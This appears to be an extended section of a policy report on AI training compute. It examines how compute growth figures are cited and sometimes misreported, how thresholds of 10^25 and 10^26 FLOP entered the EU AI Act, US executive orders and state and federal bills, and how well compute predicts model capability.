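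*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) has a chart headed "Training compute of notable models", but the caption gives a six-month doubling time for "the most cutting-edge AI models". Many notable models are far from the frontier. The change in wording made little difference to the doubling time, since training compute for the largest models had been doubling only slightly faster than for notable models as a whole. It matters more when a reader wants to know how many models a rule for cutting-edge systems would cover.

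In another case, the figure seems to have been applied to a different quantity. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), discusses notable models in its research and development overview and then says "the computing power behind these models" has grown roughly 3.3 times a year since 2022. Epoch AI gives the same rate, also since 2022, for the total capacity of the AI chips that all the major designers have produced. The AI Index figure probably came from there, especially as the same sentence goes on to discuss the Taiwanese foundry that makes nearly all the chips. Anyone who took the sentence to be about training and compared it with Epoch AI's fivefold rate would wrongly conclude that growth in training compute had slowed sharply.

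Some writers argue that more compute leads to more capable AI and give evidence for it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a policy paper, says that investments in compute "have reliably delivered capability improvements" and cites research on that relationship. Others present compute growth as evidence of growing capability without explaining the connection. Globaia's web page about the acceleration of AI opens with "Capability is compounding" and gives fivefold annual growth in compute as its first piece of evidence.

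### Two versions of "44 times"

Two articles from the trade site Tech Jacks Solutions report the same figure inconsistently. *The 44x Problem* (2026) says that frontier training compute grew about 44-fold a year between 2023 and 2026, compared with 3.8-fold a year between 2010 and 2022. The summary of *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026) says that compute is growing about 44 times faster than the earlier baseline, but the body of the article gives the figure as 44-fold a year. Both articles credit a May 2026 update by Epoch AI and acknowledge that they have no working link to it.

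The two phrases describe very different rates. Forty-four times the old rate of 3.8 would be growth of about 167 times a year. *The 44x Problem* also divides 44 by 3.8 and concludes that compute is growing more than 11 times faster than before. Growth rates are usually compared by doubling time, and by that measure the growth would be less than three times as fast. A quantity that grows 44-fold a year doubles every 2.2 months, and one that grows 3.8-fold doubles every 6.2 months.

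Even the lower version, 44-fold growth a year, can't be right. Three years of it from GPT-4 would put the largest training run at about 1.7 × 10^30 FLOP, more than 3,000 times the largest that Epoch AI knows of. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so at 40% utilisation the data centre would need about 90 years to finish such a run. Three years of fivefold annual growth would give a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which the same data centre could finish in about seven weeks.

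The 44 may be a misprint for 4.4, the annual growth rate that Epoch AI gives for notable models since 2010. In that case somebody also attached the wrong years, since Epoch AI's figure covers the whole period, including the supposedly slower baseline. The number may instead have begun as a median, because *Epoch AI May 2026* describes its figure as "median" frontier compute. The median for notable models in *AI Sovereignty* rose 48-fold between 2023 and 2024, and a slightly different version of the data could easily give 44. Somebody would then have mistaken one year's growth in the typical model for the annual growth rate of the largest ones. *AI Sovereignty* came out in June 2026, too late to be the source. Neither article gives enough information to tell which explanation, if either, is right.

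Tech Jacks Solutions made a second mistake that seemed to confirm the first. It reported that the number of models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP had risen from 12 to more than 30 between 20 April and 2 May 2026, and suggested that Epoch AI had either found many new releases or revised its estimates. But Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 such models by June 2025, so the count of 12 was wrong or long out of date. The site called a burst of new models consistent with 44-fold growth and told companies that their compliance plans rested on the wrong baseline.

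Readers can also misunderstand a correct figure when it is worded as "times faster". DataHub's *The Trillion Fold Rise* says that compute grew at four to five times the pace of Moore's law, apparently a misreading of Epoch AI's "four to five times a year". The sentence happens to be accurate if pace means the number of doublings in a given period, because compute doubled every five to six months and Moore's law has a doubling every two years. But a reader who multiplied the yearly growth under Moore's law by four or five would get about six to seven times a year.

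### What the witnesses asked for

Witnesses who want export controls have recently used another kind of compute figure, the gap between American and Chinese chips. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified to a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee in December 2025 that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best and that companies made far more of them, "likely by two orders of magnitude" (Chhabra 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). His footnote for these figures cites testimony that two administration officials gave to Congress that June.

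David Feith, a Hudson Institute fellow and former National Security Council official, testified before the Senate Banking Committee six months later. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, Feith (2026) said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei. He expected Huawei to make only 1–2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He also cited an Epoch AI estimate of chip smuggling, including its range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents and its median of about 660,000. A growth rate for training compute would have been little use to him because it doesn't show which country is ahead.

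Even so, Feith's argument needs a link between chips and capability. He said that frontier AI "increasingly rewards scale", but gave no footnote for this claim, although most of his chip figures have one. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute used a statistic closer to capability when he testified to a House committee in April 2026. He cited Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023 (Mahmood, 2026, *Congressional Testimony*).

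| Witness | Compute figure | What the witness used it to show | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman, OpenAI, 2018 | 300,000-fold growth since 2012 | AGI could arrive sooner than people expect | Government measurement of AI progress |
| Clark, Anthropic, 2022 | More than 300,000-fold growth since the early 2010s | Universities can't afford frontier research | Public computing for researchers, and full funding of the CHIPS and Science Act |
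| Amodei, Anthropic, 2023 | Yearly growth in chips, chip speed and algorithms | Dangerous abilities could arrive in two to three years | Mandatory safety tests, a secure chip supply chain, and money for measurement |
| CoreWeave, 2025 | 100,000-fold growth from 2018 to 2025 | Access to compute limits AI development | More electricity, faster permits, uniform rules, and "calibrated" export policy |
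| Chhabra, Anthropic, 2025 | US chips four times as capable as China's | Chips are the best means of holding China back | Stricter export controls |
| Feith, Hudson Institute, 2026 | Nvidia chips five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's | The US has a lead that weak policy could waste | A package of export-control bills |

Some of these requests are compatible. A committee could, for example, both pay for university computing and build power stations. The conflict is sharpest between Amodei and CoreWeave. Amodei accepted that rigorous testing might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development" and that the slowdown might be necessary, while CoreWeave argued that "every month of delay represents lost ground". CoreWeave also warned that poorly designed export controls could help foreign competitors, while Feith and Chhabra wanted tighter controls.

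The same trend can support both sides because it doesn't show whether faster growth is good. Brockman and Amodei used it as evidence of speed, to argue that lawmakers should prepare for what was coming. Clark and CoreWeave used it as evidence of cost, to argue for help in paying for or building more computing. Each request followed mainly from the witness's added belief about what would happen if compute kept growing, or if some group couldn't get enough of it.

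The witnesses also had something to gain. CoreWeave was using about 360 megawatts of power at the end of 2024 and had contracted for 1.3 gigawatts, so cheaper electricity and quicker permits would help it directly. It also had a contract worth nearly $12 billion to supply computing to OpenAI. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers whom chip controls are meant to slow. The tests Amodei proposed would have applied to his own company as well as its rivals, though an established developer could probably meet the cost more easily than a newcomer. Brockman asked the government for more studies like the one OpenAI had just published. Feith, who did not represent a company, had held government posts dealing with technology and China and had long been close to the policy he was defending.

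These interests explain the requests better than they predict the accuracy of the figures. CoreWeave gave a higher total than its source supported, but the growth was real. Clark had a stake in sounding alarmed about the cost of research, yet his number was far below what OpenAI's trend would have produced if it had continued.

### Why the numbers persuade

Theodore Porter, a historian of science, argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials and experts turn to numbers mostly when outsiders distrust their judgement. A calculation that follows fixed rules seems to leave less room for favouritism, so it can persuade people who have no reason to trust the person presenting it. One of his examples was the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed cost-benefit analysis of dams and other projects under pressure from rival agencies and Congress.

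Brockman's testimony fits this account well. OpenAI was less than three years old, and he answered the GAO witness's doubts about his claim by contrasting measurement with intuition. Amodei's testimony fits it badly, because he gave the senators rates without sources and vouched for the trend as one of its discoverers, so they had to rely on his authority to accept the numbers. The compute figures in testimony also lack the fixed rules that Porter described. OpenAI chose the 15 systems itself, and CoreWeave didn't show how it calculated its figure of 100,000.

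In "Commensuration as a Social Process" (1998), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens pointed out that measuring unlike things in a common unit makes them easy to compare, but also makes it easy to forget whatever the unit leaves out. AlexNet labels photographs and AlphaGo Zero plays Go, so it would make no sense to say that one is 300,000 times better than the other. Measuring their training in FLOP puts both on one scale. Brockman then converted that scale into battery life, and Amodei combined it with algorithms and called the result power or intelligence. Esty could then talk about "advances" without naming any task that a system had learned to do.

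Their idea explains less about the disagreement over policy. Cost-benefit analysis expresses the advantages and disadvantages of a dam in dollars, so the result can at least appear to settle whether to build it. FLOP measures neither benefit nor harm, so witnesses who accept the same compute trend still have to argue about everything that would decide what to do.

The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry studied international indicators of human rights and violence against women in *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016). She found that people who design indicators tend to rely on existing data, since gathering new data is slow and expensive, and that this shapes what the indicators measure. OpenAI's reason for counting compute, that algorithms and data were harder to track, closely matches her description. Clark did something similar when he compared the United States with China using counts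 of papers, citations and patents from the AI Index, which are easy to collect but give only a rough idea of which country can build better systems.

Convenience was only part of the reason for choosing compute. OpenAI could have measured the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the largest data centre, but it chose compute per model because it thought that number was "most likely to correlate" with how powerful the best models are. Merry's account better explains what happened after developers stopped publishing details. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a web summary of the AI Index chapter, notes that frontier developers have stopped reporting parameter counts and that training compute, "which can be estimated independently", has continued to rise. Those estimates depend on many of the same disclosures.

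## How a compute figure becomes a legal threshold

Most compute figures in testimony describe growth, but a law that singles out the largest models has to specify an amount. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, and EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 for the AI Act that December. Most compute thresholds since then have used one of these two figures.

### From a growth rate to a fixed amount

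In principle, somebody drafting a law can start with the largest training run on record, apply the growth rate, and forecast when the largest run will pass a given amount:

Years until crossing = log(threshold ÷ largest run) ÷ log(annual growth)

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is five times the estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train GPT-4, the largest run in this example. If training compute grows fivefold each year, a model reaches the threshold in one year. At fourfold growth it takes 14 months, and at sixfold growth 11 months. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, this method would have predicted the first model above 10^26 FLOP in early 2024.

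The first crossing Epoch AI recorded, by Grok-3, came in February 2025, almost a year later than the trend predicted. The trend was closer on the size of the largest training run. It predicted about 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP for July 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, released that month, is 5 × 10^26. Record compute rises in jumps because a developer may go a year or more between record runs, so a trend can be roughly right for years and still miss the date of a particular crossing.

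The drafter also needs to know how many models the threshold will cover, which depends on how much compute the other models used compared with the largest. If the largest training run is twice the threshold, only models within a factor of two of it are covered, but if it is 50 times the threshold, a company can be far behind the leader and still be covered.

The last step is to pick a round number. Neighbouring powers of ten are about 17 months of growth apart, so rounding can easily matter more than the difference between a fourfold and a sixfold growth rate. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have been as defensible as either of the thresholds in use, but it would have suggested more precision than anyone had, since the GPT-4 estimate was so uncertain.

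### Why 10^25 and 10^26

Neither the AI Act nor the executive order includes a calculation like this one, and the official explanations are short. A recital in the AI Act describes training compute as a relevant approximation of a model's capabilities, given the state of the art when the Act took effect. In a Q&A published in December 2023, the European Commission said that 10^25 captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. This suggests that the EU first decided which models it wanted to cover, then set the threshold a little below their training compute.

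The executive order gave no reason for setting its threshold at 10^26 operations. It defined the models it covered by their abilities, such as helping people without expertise to make biological weapons, and told the Secretary of Commerce to work out technical conditions for identifying them. The 10^26 figure was to apply until the Secretary had done so. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that kept the figure, but never finalized it.

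In 2023, the EU's threshold was half of GPT-4's estimated compute, so it covered models that people were already using, while the American threshold was five times that estimate and covered only models that did not exist yet.

American legislators then seem to have copied the number from the order. California's SB 1047 appeared about three months later with the same 10^26 and the same unusual phrase, "integer or floating-point operations", which recurs in California's later law and in two congressional texts from 2026. Including integer operations stops a developer from avoiding the threshold by training with whole-number arithmetic. Copying keeps the laws consistent, but a fixed threshold covers more models as training compute grows. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would have grown about 80-fold between the executive order and the House bill of July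 2026 that uses the same threshold. The threshold began at five times the compute of the largest known model, but by then it would have been well below that of the largest ones.

### What the executive order and the EU's Act required

The executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies training a model above 10^26 FLOP, or planning to, had to report their training activities, their protections against theft of the model's weights, and their safety test results to the government. A lower threshold applied to models trained mainly on biological data. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, about a month before the release of Grok-3, so no model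 that Epoch AI places above the threshold came out while it was in force.

The Commerce Department used the number again in an export rule issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule would have required a licence to send abroad the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule.

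The EU AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for capability. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and it classes models with such capabilities as posing systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

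The Act lets a developer contest the presumption by arguing that its model, although above the threshold, exceptionally does not pose systemic risk. It also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as test results, the number of parameters and the number of business users in the EU.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. That standard rises as models improve, but the compute threshold stays fixed. In 2023, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP was close to the standard. In late 2026, a model with GPT-4's abilities is far below it, but the Act still presumes that such a model meets it unless the Commission changes the threshold.

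South Korea chose the higher figure. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and the implementing decree applies safety duties to systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP.

### The state laws

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down fully, according to the bill summary in LegiPlex's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. A later analysis by California State Assembly committee staff lists other duties, including third-party audits and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The bill would also have created a state agency called the Board of Frontier Models.

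Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to selecting models by cost and size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security.

A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 40% utilisation could perform 10^26 operations in about a month, and xAI had built one of roughly that size by the end of 2024. Yet California Compute's *SB 1047 Explained*, an explainer from the time, compares the figure to humanity's entire known computing capacity running for several months, which gives an idea of how it sounded to people following the debate.

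A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but requires much less of developers. A developer that meets only the compute threshold must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a new model. The main duty, to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, falls on developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to California State Assembly committee staff. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The compute threshold was no better at identifying dangerous models in 2025 than in 2024, but a mistake would have smaller consequences because the law mostly requires disclosure.

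SB 53 also counts compute cumulatively, adding any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes to the original training run. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is covered, although neither stage would have crossed the threshold by itself. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining compute, which would leave this model out.

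New York's legislature passed the first version of its RAISE Act in June 2025, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered cheaper models produced by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's outputs to get some of the large model's ability with little compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to California's law, including a $500 million revenue test for the heavier duties. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

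Illinois lawmakers passed a similar bill, SB 315, in May 2026. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two state laws as oversight based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The federal bills

No US federal law sets a compute threshold for AI models, but several bills would. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a Department of Energy testing programme for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have had to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and only Congress could have approved a change to the threshold.

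The next two texts came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, set a threshold of 10^26 and counted post-training compute toward it. But it covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the state laws apply a revenue test only to large developers. Under the draft, a research company with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue could have trained a model of any size without being covered.

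Press coverage sometimes left out the compute condition. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes the draft's large frontier developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue, a description that would also fit thousands of companies that have never trained a model.

On 23 July 2026 the two representatives introduced the frontier-model part of the draft as a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. It dropped the revenue condition for basic coverage and set up three levels of duties:

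| Level | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a risk plan; pay for a yearly independent audit |
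| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Let a government-licensed verifier assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

The bill counts revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies. Both conditions must hold, so a developer that spent $20 billion but earned only $4 billion would not need a verifier, even if it had the most capable model in the world.

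The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce restrict or suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary would have to justify an order if the developer asked for a hearing. Crossing 10^26 would make a developer subject to this power, but the Secretary would need evidence about the particular model to use it.

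The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Its definition of a frontier model does not refer to that harm. Instead, the Act instructs a new Commerce official to set the compute threshold so that it includes the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes the rest, taking better algorithms into account. But the official could only raise the threshold. If better methods made a model at 3 × 10^25 operations as dangerous as an earlier one at 10^26, the official could not lower the threshold to include it.

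Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a different kind of bill on the same day. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the technical ability to throttle or shut down their AI systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it after certain incidents. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), Lieu's office says the bill targets "the most powerful AI systems". The bill covers systems whose computing power would have cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology and offer it to others.

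A threshold set in dollars covers more compute as chips improve. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% utilisation, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. If chip performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.49 a year, Epoch AI's current estimate, the same money buys about 5 × 10^26 FLOP five years later. The equivalent compute threshold would rise without anyone amending the law, but much more slowly than the largest training runs have been growing. SB 1047 required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost. At $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million, so a model just above the compute threshold would have met the cost test at first, but a similar model trained about a year later would not.

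The Kill Switch Act's wording is also broader because it counts computing used to "develop" a system, which might include experiments and failed runs as well as the final training. But it is narrower in that a model kept for a company's own staff would not bring the company under the Act, even if it was the company's best.

In October 2026 Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The draft uses the EU's threshold of 10^25, so it would cover many more models than the FRONTIER Act. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model. The choice between a threshold of 10^25 and one of 10^26 affects how many models a law covers, but not what it requires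 of their developers.

By early December the proposals had become much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte had not joined, has no binding federal safety standards. Unlike the July version, it would leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release.

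The SAFE draft would also let its regulator control growth rates directly, by requiring a developer to set and keep to limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". So far, people have used growth rates to argue for a threshold or predict when models would cross it. If the regulator let a developer's training compute no more than double each year, a developer whose largest run was 5 × 10^26 FLOP could reach 10^27 a year later, compared with 2.5 × 10^27 at the recent pace of fivefold growth a year.

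A limit on inputs would be easier to write than a limit on the growth of capabilities, since developers know how much compute they use. A limit on capability growth needs a scale on which growth has a clear size, and the points of the Epoch Capabilities Index don't provide one. The regulator would also have to decide what to do about better algorithms.

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. At fivefold annual growth, the largest training run would be about 11 times bigger by then.

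The table leaves out the three bills of December 2026.

| Measure | Compute threshold | Financial conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | 10^26 | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | In force |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Computing cost above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | Law |
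| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | Law |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | 10^26 | None | Proposed |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million; above $500 million for large developers | Partly reintroduced as the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10^26 | Revenue and spending tests for heavier duties | Since revised |
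| AI Kill Switch Act, 2026 | None | Computing cost above $100 million and revenue of at least $500 million | Proposed |
| Anthropic's draft, 2026 | 10^25 | | Leaked draft |

### Compute as a first filter

In the most careful defence of these thresholds, Heim and Koessler say they think regulators should use training compute as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but not to decide what safety measures a developer has to take. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, published by the Institute for Law and AI. Heim co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups.

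The strongest argument for a compute threshold is timing. A regulator may want a developer to protect a model's weights from theft, and that protection has to be in place by the time training finishes. Test scores and user numbers come too late for this, but a developer knows the compute of a planned run in advance. The FRONTIER Act can therefore cover companies that have only begun to train a model.

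A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because cutting a model's training compute usually makes it perform worse, while developers can change its number of parameters without much effect on performance. Compute is expensive, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies without a written exemption. Pistillo and colleagues add that compute is objective and quantifiable. Outsiders such as cloud companies can help check how much a developer used, though less easily when the developer owns its data centres.

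A compute filter needs a second stage, and not every law has one. The EU's Act comes closest to the papers' advice, because a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. SB 53 and the July version of the FRONTIER Act have no equivalent. They define a frontier model by the threshold of 10^26 operations alone, so a harmless model above it is covered and a dangerous one below it is not. That may be good enough for a duty to publish a report. Errors matter more when a developer must get a licence before release, because they could keep a useful product off the market or let a dangerous one avoid review.

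Revenue and spending tests don't supply the missing stage because they assess the company without examining the model. They do serve a sensible purpose, matching compliance costs to a company's ability to pay. In its June 2025 report, a panel of experts that Newsom convened after the veto found that compute was the most attractive cost-based measure but was best combined with other measures.

### How many models will cross

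Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed the two common thresholds. They projected the total compute developers would use for training and divided it among models of different sizes based on past allocations. By the end of 2028, they expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with 90% confidence.

Developers would have to add about 20 models a year to Epoch AI's June 2025 count for 10^25 to reach even the low end of Kumar and Manning's forecast, and almost 80 a year to reach the high end. For 10^26, Epoch AI's projection implies roughly 100 models at the end of 2028, in the middle of Kumar and Manning's range. The two forecasts draw on much the same history of training runs, so their agreement is only weak evidence for either.

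Kumar and Manning found that a fixed compute threshold would cover more new models each year. A threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

Nobody outside the companies and regulators can tell how accurate the forecasts have been, because Epoch AI's list of notable models with known compute stops in September 2025. The forecasts could be too high if developers use more of their computing to run models than to train new ones, or too low if counting post-training compute toward the total pushes more models over a threshold.

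The number of companies with heavy duties should grow much more slowly than the number of models, because one developer can release several models a year. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version of the FRONTIER Act, predicts that roughly five companies will reach its top level. Each would need a verifier to assess its safety measures, however many of its models were above 10^26.

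## How well training compute predicts capability

A compute threshold works as a filter only if models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. They do, because more compute lowers a model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, and models with lower loss tend to do better on tests of ability. Researchers have a formula relating compute to loss, but the link between loss and ability is a looser correlation that has shifted as developers changed how they train models.

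### From compute to loss

A language model predicts text one token at a time by giving each possible next token a probability. Researchers calculate the loss by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results over the whole text (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). If the model gave the right token a probability of 50%, the loss on that token is 0.69, compared with 0.11 at 90% and zero at 100%. Some researchers call the loss log-perplexity or cross-entropy.

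The usual scaling law for compute is:

L = L_min + a × C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. L_min is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model can predict text perfectly, and any loss above L_min is reducible. Researchers find a and α by training a series of models with different amounts of compute and fitting a curve to their losses. They can then use small runs to forecast the loss of a large one.

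In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, estimated that α is about 0.05 for language models. With that exponent, five times as much compute cuts the reducible loss by about 8% (5^(−0.05) ≈ 0.92). Halving the reducible loss takes about a million times as much compute (2^20).

Each fivefold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by the same percentage, so the absolute reduction shrinks each time. If the reducible loss starts at 1.0, the first increase removes 0.08 and the tenth removes less than 0.04. A developer whose compute grows at a steady rate should therefore see its loss fall a little more slowly every year, unless its methods improve.

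The relationship between training compute and loss changes as training methods improve. In 2022, for example, DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text, and that smaller models trained on more text reached a lower loss with the same compute. A curve fitted to compute and loss therefore describes only the training method that produced it.

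### From loss to ability

Suppose a model has to get 20 steps right in a row to fix a bug. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. On a one-step task, the same improvement would raise the score only from 90% to 99%. A smooth fall in loss can therefore appear as a slow gain on one test and a sudden one on another, and the loss alone doesn't show which abilities will come next. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said of OpenAI's models that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

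Loss can also fail completely as a measure of ability. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs in ordinary text, but it could still be extremely capable.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models' abilities on one scale, but the size of a point is a convention. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places other models according to which questions they answer correctly. A point is one-twentieth of the gap between those two models, and its definition doesn't involve loss or compute.

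Post-training weakens the link further because pretraining loss describes only the base model. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the index and o3 scored 149. He attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Before reasoning models, scores rose about 6 points with each fivefold increase in compute. At that pace, a 22-point gain would have accompanied roughly 370 times as much compute.

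Ivanov tested how well loss predicts the index using 19 open-weight reasoning models (models whose weights anyone can download) released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each base model's loss and fitted a formula that predicted the index score from the loss and the release date. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. But at a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the rate at which the best open-weight models improved over the same period. Ivanov was unsure whether this would hold for the leading developers' closed models.

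### How tight the relation is

Over a wide enough range, compute predicts capability fairly well. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) notes that earlier research found a roughly log-linear relationship between compute and performance, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute brings a similar gain in score. But larger models also tend to be newer. The paper used release date as a second predictor because it is a proxy for both better algorithms and larger training runs. If compute and release date rise together, a chart of scores against compute makes some of the gains from five or ten years of better methods look like gains from compute.

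Comparing models from one developer and one period removes much of that problem. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the results of many tests on a single scale, much as the ECI does, and compares them with training compute. Within each generation of Meta's LLaMA models, scores rise with compute, but at a different rate in each generation. A developer therefore can't assume that a tenfold increase in compute will raise scores as much in its next generation as it did in the last.

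The index is often too imprecise to show a difference between models trained with similar amounts of compute. Even at the faster recent pace of about 14 points for each fivefold increase in compute, doubling compute goes with a gain of only about 6 points. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-5.2 a score of 152, with an interval from 149 to 157. That interval is 8 points wide, which makes it hard to tell from test scores whether a model just above a legal compute threshold is better than one just below it.

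The speed-up that came with reasoning models does not appear in every test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability and judged each curve by how well it predicted results not used to fit it. On three measures, progress had sped up since 2023. Two separate lines fit these measures best, with reasoning models starting higher than other models and improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The three measures that sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so progress in other kinds of work may have been slower.

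### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency improves when a developer can reach the same performance with less compute. Better model designs and training procedures contribute, and most estimates also count better training text. To measure these gains, researchers usually choose a level of performance, find the model that reached it with the least compute in each year, and calculate how quickly that amount has fallen. They can also fix the amount of compute and measure how much more capable the models trained with it have become.

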